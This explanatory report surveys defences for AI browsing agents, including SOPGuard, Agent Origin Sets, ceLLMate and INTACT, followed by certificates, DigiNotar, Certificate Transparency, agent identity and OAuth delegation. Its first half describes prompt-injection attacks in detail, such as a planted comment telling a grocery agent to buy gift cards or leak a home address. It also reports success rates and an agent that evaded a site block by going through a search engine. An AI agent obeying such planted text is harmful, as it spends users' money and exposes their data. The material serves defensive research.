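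Wang and colleagues measured how well this works by having agents combine data from two to ten origins, with 100 test cases at each of five levels. They scored each answer by dividing the number of origins that appeared in both the correct and predicted sets by the number that appeared in at least one of them. If the correct labels were recipes.example and groceries.example and the predicted set contained only groceries.example, the score would be one half. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every level, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower.

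Not every labeling mistake lets text through. If the shopping list loses its recipes.example label and the agent then tries to post it on a third site, SOPGuard still finds a mismatch. But if the agent types the list into the grocery site, the one remaining label matches and the text goes through unchecked, which is the error an attacker would aim for.

The researchers tried this on 100 sampled cases, with planted text that also told the model to treat the current page as the only source of what it was about to write. Hand-written versions hardly raised the violation rate. Versions that another model refined over many attempts raised it slightly, but needed many more queries. These results are encouraging, but the designers of a defence are rarely its most dangerous attackers, and Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

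SOPGuard cut violations to 0.00 on SOPBench, the researchers' own benchmark, both with planted text and in the iframe cases where BrowserOS had leaked every time. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer, and the extra model calls add to the cost. The researchers found no significant loss of ability on four sets of tasks, but with only five runs per comparison, they could easily have missed a small one. The benchmark results also don't show how people would respond to the pop-ups.

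SOPGuard checks text that the agent enters, so it has nothing to compare when the agent only clicks. Shahriar and colleagues measured leaks through an agent's choices, and these could occur without a warning.

### The grocery errand under three designs

The table shows how each design handles the same steps. It assumes the full version of Agent Origin Sets, with recipes.example as a read-only origin and groceries.example as a read-writable one.

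| Step | Trail of Bits' rule | Agent Origin Sets | SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the grocery site after reading the recipe | Refused | Allowed if the gating function finds it relevant | Allowed |
| Type "mozzarella" into the grocer's search box | Never reached | Allowed | User decides |
| Type "gift card" because the comment says to | Never reached | Within the sets, but the critic may reject it | User decides |
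| Go from the grocer's account page to the recipe site and type in the home address | Refused | Refused, because the recipe site is read-only | User decides |

Chrome's design works best here because it can complete the errand and still keep the address off the recipe site, as long as the gating function sorts the two origins correctly. If the user also wanted the agent to post a comment under the recipe, recipes.example would have to be writable, and the sets would no longer stop the agent from sending the address there.

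SOPGuard compares origins but doesn't check the user's request, so it shows a pop-up for the mozzarella even though the user asked for that transfer. If the agent searches for ten ingredients one by one, the user may have to approve ten transfers. Wang and colleagues say the pop-up names the two origins involved, which are the same for the gift card as for the mozzarella. Someone who has just approved the mozzarella, the mince and the tomatoes could easily approve the gift card too. One participant at the W3C session called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a human in the loop.

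### Checking requests instead of clicks

A user might want a finer rule, such as letting the agent fill the cart but not place the order. This is nearly impossible to write as a rule about clicks. Meng and colleagues point out that a click at the coordinates (246, 1023) can mean very different things depending on the site, its state and the screen size. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. In a preliminary experiment, they blocked an agent from going directly to Hacker News, and it got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

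ceLLMate is a browser extension that intercepts each HTTP request the browser sends to a site and checks it against a policy, whichever agent is in use. Clicking a "Place order" button has no effect on the user's account until the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and that request has a stable meaning. On the code-hosting service GitLab, for example, a certain kind of request to one address always adds a login key to the user's account.

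Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, a file that shows what requests mean by matching them to named actions such as ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. The site or another trusted party also writes a library of policies that each allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition, such as a total of no more than $50. It is unclear whether sites would do this work.

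When the user gives the agent a task, ceLLMate uses a language model to pick the smallest set of policies that covers it. The model receives only the user's prompt and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page cannot influence the choice. The user reviews the selection once, in a dialog that lists the policies and any limits, and the selection then stays fixed until the user changes it. ceLLMate blocks requests to unrelated sites and grants no access if the prompt doesn't name a site. For instance, "buy a coffee maker" would fail unless the user added "on Amazon".

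Even a simple spending limit is hard to write. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page beforehand and remember it. An agent with a $50 limit could also check out two carts at $49 each, so the policy needs a counter.

Three language models chose the right policies for at least 94 percent of tasks in each of three categories: shopping, travel and code hosting. They did less well on the 32 shopping tasks that also contained values to fill in, such as a price limit or a quantity, getting both the policies and the values right 81 to 97 percent of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Users who spot such errors can correct them in the dialog.

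To test ceLLMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues mapped 51 GitLab actions by hand. They treated the agent as if the attacker fully controlled it, replacing it with 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals directly, including deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7.25 percent longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15 percent longer with 300.

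All of those attacks needed an action that the policy forbade, so the experiment shows that the enforcement code works but provides little evidence about attacks that use only permitted actions. The benchmark also contained attacks on Reddit, but Meng and colleagues left them out because posting a comment was permitted and only the content was harmful. ceLLMate also doesn't track data from one site to another, so an agent allowed to read the grocery account and post on the recipe site could post the customer's address there.

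### One element at a time

Chrome can hide an iframe whose origin is unrelated to the task, but Iqbal objects that a lot of outside content isn't in iframes. When a site loads an advertiser's script, the script can write a "Buy Now" button into the site's page. The browser then attributes the button to the host site, so a filter based on origin would leave it in place, and the agent would treat it as the site's own.

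Iqbal measured how common this is on the home pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026, using a browser that recorded which script had created or changed each element. On an average page, the recordings traced 22.7 percent of elements to third parties, compared with 10 percent by the browser's usual method. Across all the pages, that method attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the host site, including about nine-tenths of those that accept text or submit forms, which an attacker would find especially useful.

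Most of the content counted in the 58.7 percent is presumably harmless and there by the site's choice. Iqbal tells parties apart by their registered domains, so samsclubimages.com counts as a third party on samsclub.com even though both belong to Sam's Club. An element can also count as third-party because an outside script changed one of its attributes. The objection to hiding frames doesn't depend on the exact number, because hiding them cannot remove what a script has written outside them.

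Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records who wrote each element and what the element can do. A link can open a page, a text field can accept typing, and a paragraph can do neither. INTACT then plans in an unusual way:

1. It cuts the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and the model picks the chunk where it can best do the task.
2. It shows the model the elements of that chunk one at a time. With each element the model gets the user's request and a log of the actions chosen so far, but no text from any other element.
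3. The model decides whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select an option.
4. Ordinary code carries out the action only if the element supports it, and asks the user first if a third party created or changed the element.

A paragraph that tells the agent to click another company's link can therefore do very little, because the model reads it only when deciding what to do with that paragraph, which has nothing to click.

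For the main experiment, Iqbal planted an attack in copies of 1,091 real pages and instructed the model to behave like an agent that obeys planted text. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed the attack on 73.1 percent of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8 percent of the attacks led to a planned step, and none could get further than a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of these attacks added their own element to the page, typically a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. Another measure was whether the agent would copy data from the page into the attacker's text field, as 546 of the attacks instructed. The conventional planner did so 345 times. INTACT never did, although it once guessed the first word.

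The consent requests would be fairly rare in ordinary use. On 979 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack, INTACT's plan contained no step that used a third-party element. When a plan did contain such a step, the element often belonged to a cookie dialog.

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks, which is probably too low. The figure counts the 40 tasks on which a language model rated the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable. The same model had made the plans, it reached no verdict on roughly a third of them, and nobody carried out the plans to check. Among the 611 tasks with a verdict on both plans, the share is 6.5 percent. INTACT is also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built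 that version.

The grocery errand shows a larger drawback. When the model reaches the grocer's search box, its input includes the user's request and the search box but not the recipe, so it can type "mozzarella" only if the user mentioned it. Iqbal designed and tested INTACT on single pages. An errand that carries information from one page to another would need an additional, controlled way to pass it on.

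### Hostile text on a permitted site

If the stranger leaves the gift-card comment among the grocer's own customer reviews, no rule about which sites the agent may visit will help, because the agent has to use the grocery site.

If the user has given the agent a shopping list directly, groceries.example is the only origin in the conversation, and Trail of Bits' rule allows every request to it. Agent Origin Sets allow clicking and typing there, so the remaining checks are the critic and the confirmation before payment. SOPGuard shows no pop-up because the review and the search box have the same origin. ceLLMate enforces the limits the user accepted, but a policy that lets the agent spend $80 at the grocer may also let it spend $80 on gift cards.

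INTACT does better because it keeps the review's text out of the decision about the grocer's "Add to cart" button. But Iqbal assumes that the site is honest and trusts what its server sends, which normally includes reviews. So if the review contains a link, the model may click it, and INTACT would not ask the user first.

A dishonest shop is even harder to guard against. One participant in the W3C discussion asked what would stop a site from steering an agent towards a slightly more expensive product that is still within the user's price limit. Shops already use marketing to steer people this way, but people differ in what persuades them, and a trick that works on one copy of an agent may well work on every copy. Another participant replied that an overpriced sweater is less frightening than a shop that can read the customer's email. That seems a fair reason to start with the outer limits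 on what an agent can do, but it doesn't explain how to prevent steering within those limits.

### Data that has to cross

The designs also lack a general way to let useful data, such as ingredients, pass between sites while blocking private data, such as a home address. The Trail of Bits design would block both. Agent Origin Sets can allow data to flow in one direction and not the other, but this works only when the private data and the useful data travel in opposite directions.

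Rules based on which site data comes from and which site it goes to don't always separate data the user wants to share from data they don't. Suppose a user asks the agent to look up which cheese was in last month's order on groceries.example, then ask in a comment under a recipe on recipes.example whether it would work in lasagne. The name of the cheese and the user's address both come from the grocery site, and either would be going to the recipe site. Chrome would have to make the recipe site writable for the agent to post the comment, and its sets would then permit either transfer. SOPGuard would give the name and the address the same label and interrupt the user for both.

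A participant at the W3C session suggested that users confirm at the start of a task which accounts the agent may read and act in, and that the browser treat the agent as logged out everywhere else. The agent would then have no access to the mailbox or the bank while handling the cheese question, but it would still need the grocery account, which contains the address.

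## How certificates let a browser check which website it has reached

A rule that confines an agent to groceries.example is useful only if the browser can tell the real groceries.example from an impostor site. Browsers use certificates to check this, in the same way whether a person or an agent opens the page.

### From certificate to connection

To get a certificate, the grocer creates two linked keys, one private and one public. The server keeps the private key secret and uses it to make digital signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make them. The grocer sends the public key to a certificate authority and shows that it controls the domain, for example by placing a random value from the authority in the domain's DNS records. The authority then signs a certificate that ties groceries.example to the public key.

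When the agent opens https://groceries.example/cart, the browser and the server begin with an exchange called a handshake. Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, describes the current version, a minor update from July 2026. On a first visit it goes roughly as follows:

1. The browser and the server each send a random number and a new public value, and each keeps a matching secret value. By combining its own secret with the other side's public value, each arrives at the same result, and both derive encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot feasibly work out the keys.
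2. The server sends the grocer's certificate, along with the certificates of the authorities behind it.
3. The browser follows the signatures. An intermediate authority signed the grocer's certificate, and a root authority signed the intermediate's. The browser has the root's certificate on a built-in list, so it accepts the chain, provided that nothing in it has expired.
4. The browser looks for groceries.example among the names in the grocer's certificate.
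5. The server signs a record of the handshake with its private key. The browser checks this signature with the public key from the certificate.
6. Each side sends a code computed from the handshake and the shared keys, which would expose any tampering. They then use session keys from the same exchange to encrypt the pages and orders.

Encryption starts before the browser knows who is at the other end, so an impostor can agree on keys with the browser. The impostor can also send a copy of the grocer's certificate, which is public, but cannot sign the handshake without the grocer's private key. A signature recorded during someone else's visit won't work either, because it covers the random numbers from that visit.

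*Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) gives the rules for comparing names. A certificate can list several names, and an asterisk can stand for the leftmost part of a name. A certificate for \*.groceries.example covers www.groceries.example, but not groceries.example itself.

### What the authority vouches for

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and other software that uses certificates. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) lists what an authority promises when it issues a certificate. The main promise is only that, at the time of issue, the authority followed a procedure for verifying that the applicant controlled the domain name or had the right to use it. The authority vouches for a company's identity only if the certificate includes it, as extended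 validation certificates do. An authority that has followed the rules may disclaim liability for losses people suffer by relying on the certificate.

A valid certificate doesn't show that a site's owner is honest or competent. A fraudster can register grocerles.example, with an "l" in place of the "i", and get a valid certificate because the fraudster controls that name. A customer who follows a link to the fake shop then has an encrypted connection to the fraudster. Authorities such as Let's Encrypt issue certificates free and automatically, so this costs the fraudster very little.

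The browser also cannot tell whether an address is the one the user meant. Saint-Andre and Salz explain that the expected name typically comes from a person who types it, from the software's settings or from a link. When an agent is browsing, its model may choose the address, perhaps after reading a hostile comment. If it chooses the misspelled grocerles.example, the browser looks for that name in the certificate, finds it and connects.

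### The DigiNotar breach

An honest grocer may choose a careful authority, but browsers will generally accept a certificate for groceries.example from any other authority they trust. The grocer's safety therefore depends on the weakest authority that browsers trust, which may be a company it has never dealt with.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began as a collaboration of notaries. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation, dates the break-in to June 17, when the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers. By July 1 the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers, and on July 10 issued the first rogue certificate. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, including one for \*.google.com, which covers Gmail's address.

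DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19 and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, which did not include the one for Google. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company kept the breach secret until someone in Iran posted on a forum about a warning they saw while logging in to Gmail. Most browsers trusted DigiNotar and gave no warning, but Chrome gave one because Google had built into it a list of the keys to accept for Google's own sites.

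By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to pose as Google. Fox-IT thinks they most likely planted false answers in DNS servers, which sent people looking for Google to the attackers' machines. Certificates should expose such misdirection, but the attackers had a certificate that browsers accepted, along with its private key. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, and those requests came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never made the check.

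Nobody could be sure that the 531 certificates were the only fraudulent ones, because DigiNotar had generally kept its log files on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, and *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, attributes its bankruptcy to the attack.

### Logging every certificate in public

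Certificate Transparency makes it much harder to keep a rogue certificate secret. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs that anyone can search, and some browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging.

According to the Certificate Transparency project, the authority first prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. The authority sends this to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate, which the grocer's server sends to every visitor. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps.

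A log has to be able to prove that it kept its promise, without making everyone download the whole log. It uses a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

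P = H(H(A), H(B))

Q = H(H(C), H(D))

Root = H(P, Q)

The log signs the root and publishes it. To prove that C is included, the log supplies only H(D) and P. The person checking computes H(C) from the certificate, combines it with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the signed root. If C were not in the log, its operator would have to find false values that produced the same root, which isn't feasible. The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles, so proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes.

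A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so an operator cannot delete an entry undetected. An operator might show different logs to different people, who can detect this by comparing roots, as Laurie explains in a draft of the standard's second version. Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later demand proof of inclusion, and the log's failure to provide it is evidence of misconduct. These checks can happen after the page has loaded, so visitors don't have to wait for them.

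Today, an intruder who broke into a certificate authority, as one did at DigiNotar, would have to log a false Google certificate before using it against people with Chrome or Safari. Google could then find it within about a day. Logging does not prevent the first misuse, and it helps only if someone checks the logs. The grocer can subscribe to a monitor, a service that searches the logs and reports new certificates for the grocer's domain. The monitor might also notice a certificate for grocerles.example, but that certificate would be valid.

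Other repairs after DigiNotar did less well. In *Mission Accomplished?*, Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) scanned 193 million domains and found Certificate Transparency in use on 7 million. They judged that only Certificate Transparency and a defence against downgrades to older protocols had enough momentum to improve the web's overall security. Key pinning, in which a site tells browsers which keys to accept for it, was rare and often misconfigured.

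A big reason for the difference is probably that every site that wanted pinning had to set it up correctly, whereas an authority can log certificates for all its customers without any change to their servers. Browser makers could then make logging compulsory by putting pressure on the authorities. Chrome required it for all certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple adopted a similar rule later that year.

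### Who can remove an authority

Each major browser maker decides which root authorities its products trust. The *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) calls Chrome's list a root store and requires every certificate on it to provide value to users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. Mozilla has its own list, and its *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* announced the retirement of some older or less suitable roots.

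The CA/Browser Forum sets the minimum rules for certificate authorities. For example, authorities must publish outside audits and check a random sample of at least 3 percent of their certificates every quarter. A new rule passes only if two-thirds of the authorities and a majority of the browser makers and other software suppliers vote for it. Google cannot exempt anyone from these rules, but it can add stricter ones and remove authorities from Chrome's trusted list at its discretion.

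On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, and mentions no break-in or false certificate. From version 139, Chrome stopped trusting certificates from the two companies whose earliest log timestamp was later than July 31, 2025. Older certificates kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to switch to another authority.

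The logs make this gentler kind of removal practical because the timestamps come from them and not from the authority, which could backdate its certificates to get around the deadline.

Google had taken similar action against Entrust, a larger authority, a year earlier. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called the decision firm but said Entrust might regain trust if it showed genuine change.

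### Why certificates now expire sooner

An authority may also need to revoke, or cancel, a single certificate, perhaps because someone has stolen the site's private key. The rules require revocation within 24 hours in some circumstances, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that authorities don't always revoke on time and that browsers' requests for a certificate's status can be slow or fail. These requests also raise privacy concerns because they can reveal which sites someone visits. A browser can check an expiry date without making a request, because the date is in the certificate.

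The ballot therefore shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the ballot, explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (2024) that the unusual final number would let authorities issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to the limit.

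Short lifetimes also limit how long outdated information stays in use. If the grocer sells its domain name, it may still hold a valid certificate and private key for a site that now belongs to someone else. Authorities can also reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain, and the ballot eventually cuts the limit on reuse from 398 days to 10. Under the old limits, a valid certificate could rest on a check up to 796 days old, and by 2029 that maximum will fall to 57 days.

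Twenty-five authorities voted in favour and five abstained in the vote that closed on April 11, 2025. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. Renewing certificates this often by hand would be tedious and error-prone. From March 15, 2027, Chrome will require every authority it trusts to support automatic renewal.

### What a version for agents would need

A grocer that wants to check an agent's identity cannot simply use this system in reverse. TLS lets a server ask the visitor for a certificate, but Chrome's policy reserves the authorities on its list for identifying servers. Site certificates that those authorities issue on or after March 15, 2027 must serve only that purpose. Agents would therefore need certificates from separate issuers, and somebody would have to decide which issuers to trust.

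Certificates for agents would also need a name to bind to. A website has a domain name, but thousands of customers may use copies of the same agent, each with different permissions. The name could refer to the company that runs the agent, to one version of the software or to a single copy working for one customer. The Agent Name Service is one attempt to supply names. A company's domain would be the easiest to check, since an issuer could ask the company to add a random value to its DNS records, as certificate authorities do now. There is no equally simple test of whether a customer has authorised an agent to spend $80 on food.

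A public log would help a company find false certificates issued in its agents' name. Publicly logging customers' permissions would be a mistake, because anyone could then see who shops where. Revocation would also have to work faster than it does on the web. An agent can finish a grocery order in minutes, so if someone hijacked it, waiting for even a 47-day certificate to expire would take far too long. Permissions that expired within the hour would limit the damage, though a customer might still want to cancel one during an order.

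It is less clear who would punish a careless issuer of agent certificates. On the web, a few browser makers can do this because almost every site needs their users, so few sites would buy certificates from an authority that Chrome no longer trusts. With agents, the grocer would check the certificate. If a single grocer stopped accepting an issuer's certificates, the grocer would lose some orders and the issuer would barely be affected.

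## Proving which agent is calling and whom it acts for

A website's certificate identifies the site to visitors, but its operator may also want to identify a visiting agent. An agentic browser normally sends the user's cookies, which show the site only that somebody is using that user's account.

### Software, company, person and permission

Suppose a company at shopper.example runs a shopping agent, and a customer tells it to buy the ingredients for lasagne. The grocer might want to know four things:

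- **Software:** which program, and which version of it, is making the request
- **Company:** who runs the program
- **Person:** whose errand it is
- **Permission:** what that person has allowed, such as spending up to $80 on food today

Knowing which company runs an agent doesn't establish which customer it acts for or what that customer has permitted. A well-known company's agent may be working for a thief who has the customer's password, and an agent the right customer sent may still spend $200 without permission. The evidence also comes from different sources. The company can prove that it controls shopper.example, but only the customer can give permission, and someone has to record that permission in a form the grocer can check.

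Even "which software" is ambiguous. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting, Flanagan (2026) observes that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An agent may also start a subagent to do part of the job, so the grocer could receive requests from a program the customer has never dealt with. Flanagan doubts that every party to a transaction needs to know all of this.

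### Web Bot Auth: a signature on each request

Sites already try to recognise automated visitors, but their methods are weak. A program can name itself in the User-Agent header, but any other program can send the same name. Sites can also check the IP address a request comes from, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses identify only the cloud company. A password shared between the agent and the site would be stronger, but the agent's company would have to arrange one with every site its agent might visit.

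*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a digital signature instead. It is a draft of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, dated September 1, 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a February 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

If the shopping agent searched the grocer's site for mozzarella, its request could look like this, with the long values shortened and one header split over several lines:

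```
GET /search?q=mozzarella HTTP/1.1
Host: groceries.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472300;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:c2ln...:
```

The Signature-Agent header tells the grocer where to find the agent's public keys. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed, which key it used, and when the signature begins and expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one lasts five minutes. The last header holds the signature itself, which the agent computes with its private key over the following text:

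```
"@authority": groceries.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://shopper.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472300;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

Here "@authority" is the host that the agent is contacting. The grocer checks the request in four steps:

1. It fetches shopper.example's key directory, a file that every participating company publishes at the same fixed path on its own domain. On later visits it can use a saved copy.
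2. It picks the public key that matches the keyid. The keyid is a hash of the key, so the grocer can recompute it.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The certificate authorities that browsers trust vouch only for servers, so in step 1 the grocer's software acts as the visitor and the agent's company proves its identity as a website. The software downloads the directory over HTTPS, and shopper.example's ordinary certificate shows where the keys came from. This requires no new kind of certificate authority. But, as with websites, a fraudster can register a lookalike domain such as shoper.example, publish keys there and sign valid requests.

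The grocer also has to record which address each key came from. If it stores keys by keyid alone, an attacker who has previously visited with a key published at attacker.example could sign a new request with that key while naming shopper.example in the header. The grocer would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to shopper.example. Shopper.example could not prevent this, because the grocer would never check its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

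### What a signed request leaves unprotected

The sample signature covers the grocer's host name but not the search. Anyone who obtained the request could copy its headers onto a different request, even an order, and the signature would verify at groceries.example until it expired. HTTPS keeps outsiders from seeing the headers, but a proxy that handles the traffic could see them. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which still leaves someone with a copy plenty of time to use it.

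An agent can tie its signature to a particular method (GET or POST) and path by signing those too. To protect the contents of an order, it must also sign a hash of the request's body. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory hash would slow all of it down. The grocer would be wise to require the hash for purchases, which it can do by rejecting a request and asking the agent for a signature that covers more.

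The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can delete the key from the directory, but each site will keep accepting it until its saved copy of the directory expires. With the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at shopper.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The grocer can use it to answer only one of its four questions, the one about the company, and the answer is only a domain name.

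### Agent Name Service: a name for each version

Agent Name Service (ANS), the standard that GoDaddy's Jared Sine recommends, is meant to identify the software as well. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives each version of an agent its own name, such as ans://v1.4.0.shopper.example. The company changes the version number whenever it changes the software, but keeps the same domain.

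To register version 1.4.0, the company sends the domain, the version number and an address where the agent accepts connections to a registration authority. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, much as a certificate authority would. The company then holds an ordinary website certificate for shopper.example and an identity certificate containing the full ANS name. Public certificate authorities cannot issue the identity certificate, because the CA/Browser Forum forbids such names in website certificates, so a private authority issues it.

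The registration authority also records the event in a transparency log, like those used for web certificates, and the company publishes DNS records that point to the log entry. When the agent connects to a service that uses ANS, it presents its identity certificate during the TLS handshake. The service checks the certificate against the private authority's root certificate, so the grocer must have chosen to install that root. Courtney and colleagues hope for many competing registration authorities under a body like the CA/Browser Forum, but list this as future work.

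An agent can also choose how thoroughly to check the service it is calling. At the lowest of three levels, Bronze, it checks only the ordinary website certificate, so it learns no more than a browser does today. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log.

ANS is still unfinished. The April 2026 draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a working group document, and was due to expire on October 15 unless renewed. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents* (Agent Name Service), describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. Other designs, including DNSid (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*), also start from domain names.

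The Agent Name Service now requires less proof of the company behind an agent than it did when first proposed. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority validated the legal entity behind an agent. The 2026 version requires only control of a domain, and a legal identifier or a certificate with a verified company name is optional. GoDaddy's design document for the project, *Agent Name Service*, gives the example of a supplier whose agent runs on a hosting platform's domain. The check confirms that the platform controls the domain, so a customer learns nothing about the supplier from it.

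### Would ANS reveal a new owner or new software?

The specifications support only part of Sine's claim that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed.

The company that runs the agent chooses the version number, and the registration authority records it without inspecting the program. According to the design document for *Agent Name Service*, the version is a label and "not a cryptographic binding to the running code". GoDaddy's marketing article *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* contradicts this by describing certificates that "cryptographically bind agents to specific code versions".

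Independent monitors can compare the log with an agent's DNS records, its published description and the public files that define how to communicate with it. None of these checks covers the model, its instructions or its behaviour.

Changes of ownership leave somewhat more evidence, and Courtney and colleagues describe three ways to notice one. The registration authority repeats the domain check at each renewal and each new version. Monitors look for a change in the domain's registered owner. The authority also revokes the old registration if a different operator registers an agent on the same domain. Each method can miss a sale. A buyer who takes over both the domain and the ANS account would pass the domain check, and many domain registrars hide owners' names for privacy.

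| What happens | What ANS can show |
|---|---|
| The company declares a new version | A new name, certificate and log entry |
| The company changes the model and declares nothing | Nothing, unless its public records also change |
| The company alters the agent's published description | A mismatch, if it registered the original |
| Someone buys the domain and the agent | Possibly a new registered owner or operator |
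| Someone buys the whole company | Nothing, if the company keeps its name, domain and account |
| The agent starts to favour its owner's products | Nothing |

Sine's example was a supplier that buys its customers' procurement agent and biases its recommendations. If the supplier bought the company that makes the agent, none of the ANS records would have to change. If it bought only the agent and its domain, a monitor might detect the new owner, but customers would still have to discover the bias themselves.

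If a customer later proves that the agent ran different software in March from what the company had declared, the log shows the declared version, and the company cannot quietly rewrite the entry. The log can also help customers who check it spot impostors, because a fraudster's lookalike domain lacks the real supplier's history.

Detecting an undeclared change would require evidence from the machine that runs the agent. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the program inside it. Courtney and colleagues leave this to future work as well. The signed statement could reveal a swapped program, but perhaps not subtle steering hidden in the documents or instructions that an unchanged program reads.

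### Signed descriptions of agents

The grocer might run its own agent to take orders from customers' agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, defines how agents find out what each other can do and pass tasks between them. Each service publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, contact address and login methods.

A publisher can sign its card so that the customer's agent can detect any later edit, such as a changed address that diverts orders to somebody else. The same data can be written with different spacing or in a different order, so the publisher converts the card to a standard form before signing it. The customer's agent repeats the conversion before checking the signature.

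A2A makes the signature optional, and a signature is only as reliable as the agent's reason for trusting the key. A fraudster can write a card for "Groceries Example" and sign it with their own key. Courtney and colleagues therefore object that A2A leaves open who an agent is and whether to trust it. ANS would fill this gap by linking the card to a verified domain and recording a hash of the registered description in the log. Neither the signature nor the hash shows that the description is true, so a shop whose card promises fresh mozzarella and next-day delivery may not provide either.

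### Delegation with OAuth

None of these mechanisms identifies the customer or shows what the customer allowed. Courtney and colleagues put the customer's authorisation in an OAuth-based delegation token, separate from the agent's identity.

OAuth lets one app use a person's account at another service. The shopping agent sends the customer to the grocer's login page, where the customer signs in and sees what access the agent is requesting. If the customer agrees, the grocer issues a token, a piece of data that the agent includes in its requests. The agent never sees the password, and the customer can later withdraw the agent's access without changing it.

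An OAuth extension from 2020, Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a token name both the customer and the program acting for the customer. For the grocery errand, it might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://shopper.example" },
  "aud": "https://groceries.example",
  "scope": "cart:write order:create",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The token lists the customer under "sub" and the agent under "act", for actor. It works only at groceries.example, lets the agent fill a cart and place an order, and expires an hour after the sample request. If the agent handed the job to a subagent, a new token could list the subagent as the actor and the first agent in a nested entry, so the grocer could see the chain of delegation.

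This is a large improvement on shared cookies, which let an agent do everything the customer can and leave no record of which of them acted. But the grocer has to build it, and a permission like "order:create" is much broader than what the customer had in mind. A later extension allows more detailed terms, such as a maximum amount, if both sides agree on how to write them.

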